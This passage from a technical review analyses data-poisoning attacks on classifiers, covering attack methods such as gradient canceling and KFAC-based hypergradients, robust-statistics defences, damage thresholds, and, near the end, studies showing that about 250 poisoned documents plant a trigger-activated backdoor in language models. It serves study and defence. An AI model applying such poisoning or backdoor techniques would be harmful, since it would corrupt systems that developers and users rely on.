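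The MNIST rows support this case. The more complex the model, the less accuracy it loses, and both networks lose less than the 3 points that the Kearns–Li bound makes unavoidable in the worst case. CIFAR-10 doesn't fit the pattern, because ResNet-18, an 18-layer network and the largest in the comparison, loses more than the small convolutional network. Poisoning also more than doubled the error rates of both networks, from 0.87 to 1.98 percent for the MNIST convolutional network and from 5.05 to 10.59 percent for ResNet-18.

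Lu and colleagues ran two older attacks on handwritten 1s and 7s, kept the ratio at three poisoned digits per 100 clean ones, and found that both attacks weakened as the training set grew. One was the back-gradient attack from 2017, which its inventors had tested on 1,000 training digits. On the full set, it lowered the three-layer network's accuracy by 0.37 points and the convolutional network's by 0.09. A likely reason is that a model trained on 100 digits of 784 pixels each can change in many ways without fitting any clean digit worse, so poison can easily change it in those ways. A model trained on tens of thousands of digits has far fewer such ways to change.

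The attacker also has to guess which model the victim will train. Poison crafted against logistic regression lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by only 0.27 points, and poison crafted against the three-layer network lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 0.13 points.

### A stronger attack in 2026

The slow step in these attacks, predicting how a change to one pixel $x$ alters the loss on held-out images after retraining, comes down to a product of three terms:

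$$-\,\frac{\partial^2 L_{train}}{\partial x\,\partial\theta}\;\; H^{-1}\;\; \frac{\partial L_{held\text{-}out}}{\partial\theta}$$

The term on the right is the direction in which the parameters must move to raise the held-out loss. The term on the left is the extra push that the pixel gives the parameters. The inverse of $H$, between them, converts that push into a distance. $H$ is the table of second derivatives of the training loss, and the parameters move far where that loss is nearly flat and hardly at all where it is steep. A network with a million parameters has an $H$ with a trillion entries, so nobody inverts it directly. Lu and colleagues used an iterative method that needs many rounds when the loss is much steeper in some directions than in others, as it usually is in neural networks.

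*Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (Liao, Dangel and Yu, 2026) replaces that step with Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, or KFAC. KFAC ignores interactions between layers and approximates each layer's part of $H$ with two small matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 500 inputs and 200 outputs, the exact part of $H$ has 100,000 rows, while KFAC's two matrices have 500 and 200 rows and take little computation to invert.

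At the same ratio of three per 100, the change raised the average accuracy loss over five runs from 2.78 to 5.40 points for logistic regression on MNIST and from 1.48 to 3.99 points for a small fully connected network. A convolutional network on CIFAR-10 lost 3.44 points instead of 2.04, and the attack took 6.2 hours instead of 21.5.

Liao and colleagues take these results as a sign that more complex models are less vulnerable. Only the two MNIST models allow a fair comparison, because the convolutional network was trained on different data. The MNIST network that lost 3.99 points also made three times as many errors as before. The CIFAR-10 figures are unreliable too. The older attack lowered the convolutional network's accuracy by 2.04 points in their tests and by 4.29 in 2022, when the clean network was about 5 points more accurate, so a difference in set-up changed the result more than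 the new method did. This comparison includes no poisoning test on ResNet-18. The sceptic can still point out that after four years of work these networks lost less than 6 points, while the spam and film-review classifiers lost 17 to 21.

### Random mistakes mostly cancel

Flipping labels is the cheapest attack and, for neural networks, close to useless. Suppose an attacker relabels a share $p$ of the images in a data set with $K$ classes and picks each wrong label at random. Among images that look like a 7, a share $1-p$ still carry the label 7, and each of the other labels appears on a share $p/(K-1)$. The correct label remains the most common one as long as

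$$1-p \;>\; \frac{p}{K-1}, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p \;<\; \frac{K-1}{K}$$

If 5 percent of the labels in a set of digit images are flipped at random to other digits, an ideal classifier trained on them would give an image of a 7 a 95 percent probability of being a 7 and about a 0.6 percent probability of being each other digit. The classifier becomes less confident, but its top answer doesn't change, so neither does its accuracy. With ten classes, this holds as long as fewer than 90 percent of the labels are flipped, because the correct label is still the most common one.

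Real training sets are finite, so random flips also fall somewhat unevenly. If 1,500 examples each pull on the model with strength 1 in unrelated directions, their combined pull is about $\sqrt{1500}$, or 39, compared with 1,500 if an attacker makes them all pull in the same direction.

Lu and colleagues also tested an extreme case, adding as many mislabelled digits as there were clean ones. Their two MNIST networks lost 0.1 and 0.07 points of accuracy. For their main experiment, they describe changing each poisoned label $y$ to $10-y$, so that every poisoned 3 is labelled 7. At this share, that rule would have labelled 3s as 7 as often as 3, so the wrong labels in the extreme test were presumably more scattered.

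Simpler models do lose accuracy. In *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, Khan and Abusager (2026) flipped random labels in MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format. They trained on 8,000 images and tested on 2,000. The table gives clean accuracy in percent.

| Data and model | No flips | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 90.05 | 87.65 | 85.90 | 83.00 |
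| MNIST, linear support vector machine | 84.00 | 81.25 | 80.45 | 79.05 |
| MNIST, random forest | 94.75 | 94.20 | 94.40 | 94.00 |
| Fashion-MNIST, logistic regression | 82.95 | 81.05 | 79.75 | 77.95 |
| Fashion-MNIST, linear support vector machine | 76.65 | 71.50 | 70.05 | 70.65 |
| Fashion-MNIST, random forest | 84.55 | 83.85 | 83.95 | 84.35 |

The worst result in the table is for the support vector machine on Fashion-MNIST, where flipping 5 percent of the labels lowered accuracy by 5.15 points. The small training set probably explains much of this. A linear classifier for ten classes and 784 pixels has 7,850 parameters, roughly one for each training image, so the flips have little chance to average out. A linear model also can't lower its confidence evenly across all images, so it partly fits the wrong labels by moving its boundaries. The random forest combines the votes of 100 decision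 trees, and a wrong label affects only the small region of each tree in which that image falls.

Khan and Abusager used a single random seed, and each test image accounts for 0.05 percentage points of accuracy. The random forest never lost more than 0.75 points, or 15 images, and on Fashion-MNIST it did better with 20 percent of labels flipped than with 5 percent. Those differences are too small to rank. The 7-point drop for logistic regression on MNIST is much harder to attribute to chance.

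### Which data sets resist

Some linear classifiers also withstand crafted poison. In *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested four of the strongest known attacks on undefended linear classifiers, using three poisoned examples per 100 clean ones. The attacks raised error by more than 30 percentage points on some data sets and by less than 3 on others. The four attacks mostly did about equally well on any one data set, so the difference had to come from the data.

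A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input $x$ by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, $w^\top x$. It then assigns the class according to which side of a cut-off the score falls on. Suya and colleagues describe a data set by three quantities, all measured on these scores with the weights of the clean classifier. Separation is the distance between the average scores of the two classes:

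$$\text{Sep} = \left|\,E[w^\top x \mid y=+1] - E[w^\top x \mid y=-1]\,\right|$$

Spread is how widely scores vary within a class. With $q_+$ and $q_-$ for the shares of the two classes in the data,

$$\text{SD} = \sqrt{\,q_+\,\text{Var}(w^\top x \mid y=+1) + q_-\,\text{Var}(w^\top x \mid y=-1)\,}$$

The room for poison is the distance between the highest and lowest scores that any permitted example can have. If $C$ is the set of permitted examples, such as images with brightness between 0 and 1,

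$$\text{Size} = \max_{x \in C} w^\top x \;-\; \min_{x \in C} w^\top x$$

Multiplying all the weights by ten would multiply each quantity by ten without changing any prediction, so only the ratios mean anything. These are the results for support vector machines:

| Data | Sep ÷ SD | Sep ÷ Size | Error before | Error added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 6.25 | 0.23 | 1.2% | 2.4 |
| Digits 6 and 9 | 6.92 | 0.24 | 0.3% | 2.7 |
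| Adult (census records) | 9.65 | 0.33 | 21.5% | 3.2 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 4.44 | 0.14 | 4.3% | 6.6 |
| Dogs and fish | 5.14 | 0.05 | 0.8% | 7.9 |
| Enron emails | 1.18 | 0.01 | 2.9% | 31.9 |
| Enron without borderline emails | 1.18 | 0.01 | 0.2% | 33.1 |

An attacker on the Enron data can submit emails whose scores span about 100 times the gap between spam and legitimate mail. On the 6s and 9s the permitted span is only about four times the gap. High accuracy beforehand is no protection: the last row is the Enron data after the researchers removed the 3 percent of emails nearest the boundary, and this nearly perfect classifier suffered the most. The Adult classifier was poor to begin with and got only slightly worse. (For the Adult data, the ratios track the added error only if one computes them on the examples that the clean classifier gets right, as the table does.)

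Room for poison matters because of a short argument. Training picks the parameters with the lowest total loss on the mixture, so the poisoned classifier's total can't exceed what the clean classifier would have scored on the same mixture. The clean classifier has some average loss $L_c$ on clean data, and its loss on a poisoned example can't exceed $\ell(\text{Size})$, the loss for missing by the full width of the permitted range. Since the loss is never smaller than the error it stands in for,

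$$\text{poisoned error} \;\le\; L_c + \varepsilon\,\ell(\text{Size})$$

with $\varepsilon$ for poisoned examples per clean one. For a support vector machine, $\ell(\text{Size})$ is 1 + Size. To get a feel for the numbers, suppose the class averages have scores of −1 and +1, so the separation is 2. The ratio for the 6s and 9s then gives a Size of about 8, and the poison term is 0.03 × 9.3, or 28 percentage points. The Enron ratio gives a Size of 200 and a poison term of about 600 points, which limits nothing.

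Suya and colleagues also trained a linear model to classify CIFAR-10 trucks and ships using features from a neural network. As they trained the neural network for longer, both ratios rose and the attacks added less error, with a correlation of −0.98. This is encouraging for developers who fit a small classifier to a good pretrained network, provided nobody has poisoned that network.

### Perturbations need most of the data

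The case that networks withstand small shares of poisoned data should be easiest to make for perturbation poisoning. When Lu and colleagues used one of the standard methods to add three perturbed images per 100 clean ones to CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 lost 0.19 points of accuracy, about as much as it lost from flipped labels. The network still reached 86.9 percent accuracy when perturbed images made up 80 percent of the training data, but fell to 19.9 percent when they made up all of it.

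The collapse in accuracy between 80 and 100 percent poisoning makes sense if the perturbations work as shortcuts. If a fifth of the training images carry no added pattern, the shortcut fails on them, and their loss stays high until the network learns what trucks and ships look like, which also helps it classify clean test images. Yu and Sakuma describe the attacker's difficulty as a conflict of aims, since the attacker wants a high loss on clean images but the developer's training lowers the loss on clean images from the same source.

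Their 2024 attack pushes a network to imitate a bad one instead of maximizing its loss directly. They first train the bad network on clean images and a second batch with random wrong labels. Alongside it they train another network on the same images, but the second batch now has correct labels and adjustable perturbations. After each step they change the perturbations to move the second network's parameters closer to those of the bad one. The attacker can use clean images similar to the developer's instead of the developer's own. The table shows the clean accuracy of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, averaged over ten runs. Without poison, the accuracy is 94.2 percent. The radius is in brightness levels out of 255.

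| Radius $r_p$ | 20% perturbed | 40% | 60% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 93.5 | 92.3 | 91.3 | 90.9 |
| 16 | 92.7 | 91.1 | 83.9 | 78.0 |
| 25 | 88.4 | 72.0 | 64.1 | 60.2 |

At least 30 of the percentage points lost in the bottom row are due to the new attack rather than a shortage of clean images, because an older method at the same radius left the network 90.9 percent accurate with 80 percent of the images perturbed. But the new attack needs a radius of 25, three times the usual one, and Yu and Sakuma say it also needs about 40 percent of the data. A developer who suspects the attack can train a separate model on each data source and drop any source whose model fails on clean images. In Yu and Sakuma's tests, this identified the poisoned source every time. Neither attack threatens a developer who has only 3 percent of images perturbed.

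### Estimators that tolerate a few percent

Statisticians were working on contaminated data long before anyone poisoned a neural network. In 1964 Peter Huber proposed a model in which each observation comes from the distribution of interest, $P$, with probability $1-p$, and otherwise from some arbitrary distribution $Q$:

$$(1-p)\,P + p\,Q$$

In Huber's contamination model, the adversary can only add observations and does so without seeing the genuine ones. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) contrasts this with a stronger model in which the adversary inspects the genuine sample before corrupting part of it. Most attackers in the poisoning literature also see the genuine data first, although many can only add examples.

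*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) points out that if the contaminated share stays the same, no estimator can converge on the true answer, however much data it has. The same is true in Kearns and Li's setting. A good estimator can still keep the error small. One outlier placed far enough away can move the average of a set of numbers anywhere, but for bell-shaped data, 3 percent contamination shifts the median by at most about 0.04 standard deviations, wherever the outliers lie.

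This doesn't carry over easily to many features. In the earlier example with 5,000 features, the poison moved the average by two standard deviations. If the poisoned examples sit slightly high on every feature, taking the median of each feature separately is no better. Each median moves by just under 0.04, but across 5,000 features the shifts add up to a distance of about 2.7. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) explains that in high dimensions, the principles behind good one-dimensional estimators seem to lead to estimators that are very hard to compute.

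The way out is to look for directions in which the data vary too much. If poison with share $p$ sits at distance $D$ from the clean average along some direction, it moves the overall average by $pD$ and adds $p(1-p)D^2$ to the variance along that direction. In the example with 5,000 features, the variance along the poisoned direction is about 142 instead of 1, though no single example looks odd. Suppose a developer knows that clean data have a variance of at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction, and keeps removing the most extreme examples until no direction has more than $2\sigma^2$. Surviving poison can then move the average by at most about

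$$pD \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{\frac{p(1+p)}{1-p}}$$

which is 0.18$\sigma$ when $p$ is 3 percent. The number of features has dropped out. With stronger assumptions the limit improves further. For linear regression on Gaussian data under Huber's model, the smallest achievable error is proportional to $\sigma p$, according to *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (2023), with $\sigma$ now standing for the noise in the outcomes.

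Sever, an algorithm that Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues published in 2019, applies the same idea to training. It treats each example's gradient as a data point, finds the direction in which the gradients vary most, and removes the examples whose gradients lie farthest out in that direction. Its error bound likewise depends on $p$ and on the spread of the clean gradients but doesn't grow with the dimension.

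That guarantee requires clean gradients with limited variance in every direction, and enough examples to measure that variance. It also requires a loss for which a small average gradient implies a good model. This is true of convex losses, which linear classifiers usually use. Large networks rarely meet any of these conditions. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so with 35,000 training images there are hundreds of directions for every example, and some will look suspicious by chance. Its loss also has many local minima, both good and bad. A network large enough to fit every training example, including the poison, ends up with gradients close to zero for all of them, so the filter has little to detect.

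Lu and colleagues tested Sever on MNIST by removing the 3 percent of examples with the highest outlier scores, which would have removed all the poison if the scores had been perfect. Sever reduced the accuracy lost to their attack from 2.79 to 2.13 percentage points for logistic regression, from 1.50 to 1.32 for the three-layer network and from 1.11 to 0.98 for the convolutional one. They call this a significant reduction and Sever a potentially good defence. However, Sever recovered only about a quarter of the lost accuracy for the linear model and an eighth for the networks, even though the attack was not designed to evade it.

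### A failed attack proves little

Most of the sceptic's evidence consists of attacks that did little damage, perhaps because they were poor attacks. In the tables in Lu and colleagues, for example, poison crafted against logistic regression lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 2.79 points, but poison crafted against the convolutional network lowered it by 3.22. The attack designed for the simpler model was therefore not the most damaging one possible. In 2026 the KFAC version lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 5.40 points, so the 2.79-point result had understated the model's vulnerability to this much poison by about half.

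Suya and colleagues ask whether the MNIST digits are robust or have only resisted the attacks tried so far. They can answer exactly only for a simplified linear classifier on data drawn from two bell curves on a line, where an optimal attacker can put all the poison at the two ends of the permitted range with the wrong labels. For real data they give an upper limit on the added error, which in the illustration above was 28 points on the 6s and 9s before counting the clean loss. The best attack added 2.7 points, so the true maximum could be anywhere in between. Lu and colleagues and Liao and colleagues give no upper limit for the neural networks.

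Calling the networks "large" also overstates what the experiments tested. The largest was ResNet-18, and crafting its poison took 162 hours on eight processors. In 2022 Lu and colleagues knew of no attempt to lower overall accuracy this way on any image set more complex than CIFAR-10, and they considered larger sets such as ImageNet too computationally demanding to attack. Large networks may therefore seem safe partly because attacking them takes so much computation, and Liao and colleagues have already cut that computation by 70 percent for the small convolutional network.

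## Thresholds and plateaus in the damage

Poisoned data might do no damage below some threshold share, and adding more might do no further damage above a second, larger share. Statisticians have had an exact version of the first idea, called the breakdown point, since around 1970. It is the smallest share of contaminated data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from its proper value.

### The breakdown point

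The average of $n$ numbers has a breakdown point of $1/n$, which approaches zero as $n$ grows, because one extreme number can move the average anywhere. The median has a breakdown point of one half, because an attacker must corrupt half of the numbers to push the median outside the range of the genuine ones.

An estimate can be badly wrong well before it breaks down. Suppose the genuine data follow a bell curve and the attacker puts all the contamination on the high side. The median then shifts upward by $d$ standard deviations, where

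$$\Phi(d) = \frac{1}{2(1-p)}$$

and $\Phi(d)$ is the share of the bell curve below $d$. The shift is 0.04 standard deviations at 3 percent contamination, 0.32 at 20 percent, 0.97 at 40 percent and 2.06 at 49 percent. The damage starts small and steepens all the way to one half, so the breakdown point marks the end of the curve and not the start of the harm.

Davies and Gather, in *The Breakdown Point*, trace the concept to Hampel's work on estimates of location, such as the mean, and describe its extension to other problems as only partly successful. The concept fits classification poorly because accuracy always lies between 0 and 100 percent, so it can't move arbitrarily far. How far a classifier's parameters move is also a poor guide to how many of its answers change. Multiplying every weight of a linear classifier by 1,000 moves the parameters far without changing any answers, while tilting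 its boundary slightly can change thousands if many inputs lie nearby.

Outliers can drive an average to infinity, but they have the opposite effect on logistic regression, a linear classifier that converts its score into a probability. Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002), in *The breakdown behavior of the maximum likelihood estimator in the logistic regression*, proved that severe outliers shrink its fitted parameters to zero and never drive them to infinity. A model with zero weights is useless because it gives every input the same probability and puts them all in one class.

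### How much poison a target needs

A different approach starts from the model that the attacker wants. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, suppose that the attacker has chosen exact parameters $w$ and ask how much poison would hold the model there. They use the same balance of clean and poison gradients as Koh and colleagues. With $\varepsilon$ poisoned examples per clean one, and $g_c$ and $g_p$ for the average clean and poison gradients at $w$,

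$$g_c(w) + \varepsilon\, g_p(w) = 0$$

If some choice of poison satisfies this equation, Lu and colleagues call $w$ reachable.

In least-squares regression, which fits a line to numerical outcomes, an attacker can reach any target with any amount of poisoned data. An example's pull on the line grows without limit as its outcome moves away from the line, so an attacker with fewer examples only has to make their outcomes more extreme.

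In logistic regression, an example's pull fades as the model becomes more confident of its label. Write the label $y$ as $+1$ or $-1$, and let $s = y\,w^\top x$ be the score in favour of that label, which is positive when the model classifies the example correctly. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-s})$, and its gradient is

$$-\frac{y\,x}{1+e^{s}}$$

The next step is to take the inner product of the balance equation with $w$, that is, to multiply each entry by the matching parameter and add up the results. Each poisoned example then contributes

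$$-\frac{s}{1+e^{s}}$$

The clean data contribute $w^\top g_c$, which measures how fast the clean loss would rise if all the parameters grew in proportion. It is positive when the target model is more confident than the clean data justify. The poison must then supply an equal negative amount, but no single example can supply much. If the model misclassifies the poisoned example, the contribution has the wrong sign. If the model classifies it correctly with great confidence, the contribution is almost zero. The best score for the attacker is about 1.28, where the model gives the poisoned label a probability of 78 percent and the example cancels 0.278. Therefore

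$$\varepsilon \;\ge\; \frac{w^\top g_c}{0.278} \;\approx\; 3.6\; w^\top g_c$$

If the clean inner product is 0.01, the attacker needs at least 0.01/0.278 = 0.036 poisoned examples per clean one, or 3.6 per 100, which makes $p$ about 3.5 percent. Lu and colleagues write the constant 0.278 as $\mathcal{W}(1/e)$, a value of Lambert's W function, and get the same factor of 3.6. They also prove that this amount is enough if the attacker can set every input entry to any value.

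A small example in the paper's appendix shows that the threshold doesn't measure harm. Three clean examples lie on a line at −1, 0 and 1, with the outer two labeled positive and the middle one negative. The best logistic fit gives all three a two-thirds probability of being positive and classifies two of them correctly. If the attacker's target is the same model with its parameters doubled, each probability rises to four-fifths, but the model's answers and accuracy don't change. Yet the clean inner product is 0.185, and the attacker would need at least two poisoned examples for every three clean ones to reach that target.

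Harmful targets, however, can need very little poison. Shrinking all of a model's weights in proportion doesn't change its predicted labels, and as the weights approach zero, so does the threshold. An attacker who can use inputs of any size can therefore produce any boundary, even one that misclassifies all the clean data, with as little poison as they like by targeting a less confident version of it. The fewer poisoned examples they use, the further out those examples must lie. The model's protection therefore comes from limits on the inputs, such as the range of pixel brightness, and the threshold alone doesn't guarantee that any share of poison is safe.

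### Damage below the threshold

Lu and colleagues tested the theory with an attack called Gradient Canceling. They first changed a clean model's parameters directly to make a harmful target, by up to 50 percent of their overall size, or 100 percent for logistic regression. They then took a random sample of clean images, kept the labels, and adjusted the pixels in small steps to bring $g_c + \varepsilon g_p$ as close to zero as possible. They trained a model from scratch on the clean and poisoned images together. The attacker knows the clean training data and the network's design.

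The table gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points. The thresholds and column headings are numbers of poisoned images per 100 clean ones. TinyImageNet is a set of 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes, and ResNet-34 is a deeper version of ResNet-18.

| Data and model | Loss at the target | Threshold | 3 | 10 | 100 | At threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, logistic regression | 70.9 | 115 | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 69.7 |
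| MNIST, three-layer network | 20.0 | 248 | 6.1 | 9.8 | 12.1 | 19.1 |
| MNIST, convolutional network | 24.8 | 98 | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 | 23.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 21.7 | 129 | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 20.0 |
| TinyImageNet, ResNet-34 | 24.8 | 108 | 13.2 | 16.1 | 20.2 | 22.8 |

When the poison ratio was at the threshold, every retrained model's loss of accuracy was within 2 points of its target's. The predicted threshold was exact on an artificial data set with two features, where the attack turned a perfect classifier into one that got everything wrong when the ratio reached the threshold, but not below it. On MNIST, when the ratio was below the threshold, the combined gradient stopped shrinking before it reached zero. The prediction was less accurate with more features, which Lu and colleagues attribute largely to the difficulty of optimising the poison.

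The threshold predicts well whether the attacker gets the exact target, but it is a poor guide to how much accuracy the model loses. With three poisoned images per 100, about a fortieth of the threshold, ResNet-18 lost 13.7 of the 21.7 points of accuracy that separate the clean model from the target. Logistic regression showed 90 percent of its target's accuracy loss at less than a tenth of the threshold. In both cases, training didn't reach the target, but it produced a model much worse than the clean one. Lu and colleagues call the threshold a phase transition, which fairly describes whether the target can be reached, but accuracy doesn't suddenly drop there.

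For models with more than two classes, the thresholds in the table are also higher than the proven minimum, which is about a quarter of the listed value for the ten-class data sets and an eleventh for TinyImageNet. Lu and colleagues used the two-class formula because it predicted their results better. The proven minimum for ResNet-18's target is still about 33 poisoned images per 100, far above the 3 per 100 at which the large loss occurred. For neural networks, the minimum is only a necessary condition, so an attacker who exceeds it may still be unable to reach the target.

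These results also weaken the case that networks withstand small shares. At 3 per 100, ResNet-18 lost 13.7 points, compared with 5.5 under the same researchers' 2022 attack, and all five models lost more than the Kearns–Li bound of 3 points. However, the poisoned digits had pixel values outside the normal range, which an ordinary image file can't store. When Lu and colleagues clipped the pixels to that range, the losses on MNIST at 3 per 100 fell to 11.3 points for logistic regression, 3.3 for the three-layer network and 5.9 for the convolutional one. Adding the Sever filter reduced them to 9.7, 2.3 and 4.4. The researchers give no clipped results for the photographs, so ResNet-18's 13.7-point loss may overstate the damage valid images could do.

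The damage also depends on the choice of target. For logistic regression, halving the target's parameters lowered its threshold from 115 to 54 per 100 and raised the accuracy lost at 3 per 100 from 23.0 to 44.1 points. The convolutional network's accuracy loss rose from 9.6 to 12.0 points. Each row of the table follows a single target as the amount of poison grows, but a real attacker could choose a different target for each amount. The true damage curve must therefore lie at or above the one in the table, and it may have a different shape.

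To prove that 3 percent poison can't reduce accuracy below 90 percent, someone would have to rule out every set of parameters with lower accuracy. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that this may not be computationally feasible for a large set of harmful models. Many attacks also have no target and look for any poison that raises the loss.

### Why accuracy levels off

In most rows of that table, the damage levels off. The convolutional network lost 20.1 points at 10 poisoned images per 100, and only another 3.7 with ten times as much poison. This is partly because the target itself loses only 24.8 points. In *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression*, Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt (2026) removed this limit by letting the attacker maximise the loss directly, and measured the damage at four budgets.

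The researchers trained logistic regression on 30 percent of each of eight small data sets and tested it on the rest. The attacker added 5, 10, 15 or 20 poisoned examples per 100 clean ones, so $p$ was 4.8, 9.1, 13.0 or 16.7 percent. The labels alternated between the two classes, and the attacker chose only the features, each within the range found in the clean training data. The researchers ran the attack from five random starting points, kept the result with the highest loss on the clean training data, and repeated everything on five random splits. The table shows the average accuracy lost, in percentage points, at each value of $p$.

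| Data | 5 per 100 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spambase (spam emails) | 26.0 | 26.7 | 26.5 | 26.7 |
| College (types of university) | 14.4 | 18.0 | 18.5 | 18.5 |
| Banknote (counterfeits) | 13.2 | 17.6 | 21.8 | 28.7 |
| OJ (choice of juice brand) | 3.5 | 6.4 | 7.9 | 9.3 |
| Ionosphere (radar signals) | 2.7 | 6.8 | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| Forensic glass | 1.5 | 12.7 | 17.2 | 17.1 |
| Biopsy (breast cancer) | 1.4 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 9.9 |
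| Smarket (stock market direction) | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

At the smallest budget, three of the eight classifiers lost well over the Kearns–Li bound of 5 points, and the other five lost less. The Spambase classifier had already lost nearly all the accuracy it would lose at any budget. The Banknote classifier kept getting worse, and it lost more accuracy when the budget rose from 15 to 20 per 100 than in either of the two previous increases. The glass classifier lost little accuracy at the smallest budget, then 11 more points at the second.

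Smarket's clean classifier was right only 51.2 percent of the time, about as often as guessing. Smarket looks the most robust because poisoning could remove almost no accuracy above chance. The small changes in its row are mostly well within the variation between splits.

The attack on Spambase kept working through the plateau. The attacker's total loss on the clean training emails rose from about 908 at the smallest budget to 998 at the largest, or from 0.66 to 0.72 per email across roughly 1,380 emails. A filter that ignored each email's content and always gave it a 39 percent chance of being spam, the share of spam in the data, would have a loss of 0.67 per email. By 5 per 100, the poisoned filter was therefore hardly more informative than this baseline.

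Accuracy probably plateaus because 61 percent of the emails are legitimate, so a filter that calls every email legitimate is still 61 percent accurate. To push accuracy much lower, the attacker has to make the filter systematically wrong, which is harder than making it useless. Loss can keep rising because it also depends on how confident the filter is in its wrong answers. Costa and colleagues add that the attacker raises the loss on the training emails, while accuracy is measured on the test emails.

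A third measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, supports this explanation. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions unrelated to the true classes. On Spambase it was close to zero from 10 per 100 onwards. On College, where 73 percent of the examples belong to one class, accuracy fell by only another half point between 10 and 15 per 100, but the coefficient fell by a further 0.10, to nearly zero. In data with unequal classes, accuracy can therefore level off far above zero, even if the attack keeps getting stronger, because the predictions are already almost unrelated to the true classes.

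The reason the data sets differ so much at 5 per 100 is less clear. Costa and colleagues suggest that some classifiers start with larger scores, so changing their answers takes more poison, and that some fitted parameters move more easily than others. They didn't measure either effect and don't claim a general rule. They also used the same penalty on large parameters throughout. This penalty matters less when there are more training examples, so part of the difference may come from the size of the data set.

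### Reading a curve from a few points

Four budgets are enough to show that the damage doesn't grow in a straight line on either Spambase or Banknote. On Spambase, the measured loss was 26.0 points at 5 per 100, whereas a straight line from zero to the 26.7 points lost at 20 per 100 would predict about 7. Results for different splits typically varied by only about a point, so chance can't explain the gap. Banknote's curve doesn't simply flatten either, because its final step is larger.

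Nobody measured accuracy on Spambase at poisoning budgets between 0 and 5 per 100, where almost all the damage occurred. Accuracy might have collapsed at 1 per 100 or fallen steadily until it reached the plateau, and the table doesn't show which.

Averaging across splits can also hide a jump. Suppose the glass classifier collapses suddenly in every split, but at 7 poisoned examples per 100 in some and at 12 in others. The average damage would then rise gradually. The drop in the Matthews coefficient varied more than twice as much between splits at 10 per 100 as at any other budget, which may reflect such a pattern. But the training sets contained only about 64 pieces of glass, so the variation could have other causes. Plotting each split separately would help show whether there is a jump.

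Each measured point is also only the damage from the best attack that the researchers found. Costa and colleagues tried to find the worst possible attack with a solver that searches the whole problem, using four methods on every combination of data set and budget. None of the 128 runs could prove within an hour that it had found the worst case. They did yield upper limits on the clean training loss for one split of each data set:

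| Data and budget | Loss from best attack found | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsy, 5 per 100 | 45.6 | 73.8 |
| Biopsy, 15 per 100 | 69.6 | 119.0 |
| Spambase, 5 per 100 | 913 | 967 |
| Spambase, 20 per 100 | 999 | 1,122 |

On Spambase, the best attack at 20 per 100 caused more loss than any attack could at 5 per 100, so the worst-case loss rises between those budgets. On Biopsy, the upper limit on the loss any attack could cause at 5 per 100 is higher than the loss from the best attack found at 15 per 100, so these figures can't establish that the worst-case loss rises between those two budgets. The limits apply to the loss on training data, and there are no equivalent limits for test accuracy.

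The missing budgets would be easy to test on models this small. The attack, including all five starts, took less than a second on average on every dataset except Spambase, where the slowest runs averaged a little over a minute.

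## Whether the share or the number of poisoned examples matters

For backdoors in language models, the number of poisoned examples can matter much more than their share. Every damage curve so far has had the poison share on its horizontal axis, on the assumption that 300 poisoned examples among 10,000 do about as much damage as 30,000 among a million. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor whether a model trained on 6 billion tokens (word fragments) or 260 billion. The paper measured what the models did after a trigger phrase, not their general accuracy. Without the phrase, the models behaved normally.

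### The same 250 documents at every size

Souly and colleagues trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training text. These documents taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They also trained some models on half or double the usual amount of text. They used three random seeds for each combination, which made 72 models in total.

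The researchers had each model continue ordinary passages with and without the trigger, then compared the perplexity of the continuations, which is low for predictable text and high for gibberish. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by 50. With 250 or 500 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while attacks with 100 documents failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016 percent of the largest's, so a 22-fold difference in share hardly affected the outcome.

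Model size and data grew together in these runs. Larger models learn more from each example, which could have offset the dilution of the poison. However, at a fixed size of 600 million or 2 billion parameters, models gave similar results whether they were trained on half or double the usual amount of text. Souly and colleagues also resumed training an existing model of 6.9 billion parameters to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. When they varied the poison share from 0.1 to 5 percent, success still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. The model needed more poisoned examples when each batch contained more of them, perhaps because it needs a certain number of separate updates on poison.

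Souly and colleagues also report high "clean accuracy", by which they mean how often the backdoor stays inactive without its trigger. A model could score 100 percent on that measure and still answer questions badly. In a separate fine-tuning experiment (further training of a finished model), they ran standard ability tests, and models with and without poison performed similarly.

### Why clean data may not dilute a backdoor

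Suppose an attacker labels pictures of a 7 as a 1. A larger data set contains more correctly labelled 7s to counteract the mislabelled ones. But if the attacker also adds a purple dot to each mislabelled 7, a model can learn that a 7 with a dot is a 1 and a 7 without one is a 7. That rule fits the correctly labelled 7s too, so adding more clean data without dots does not correct it.

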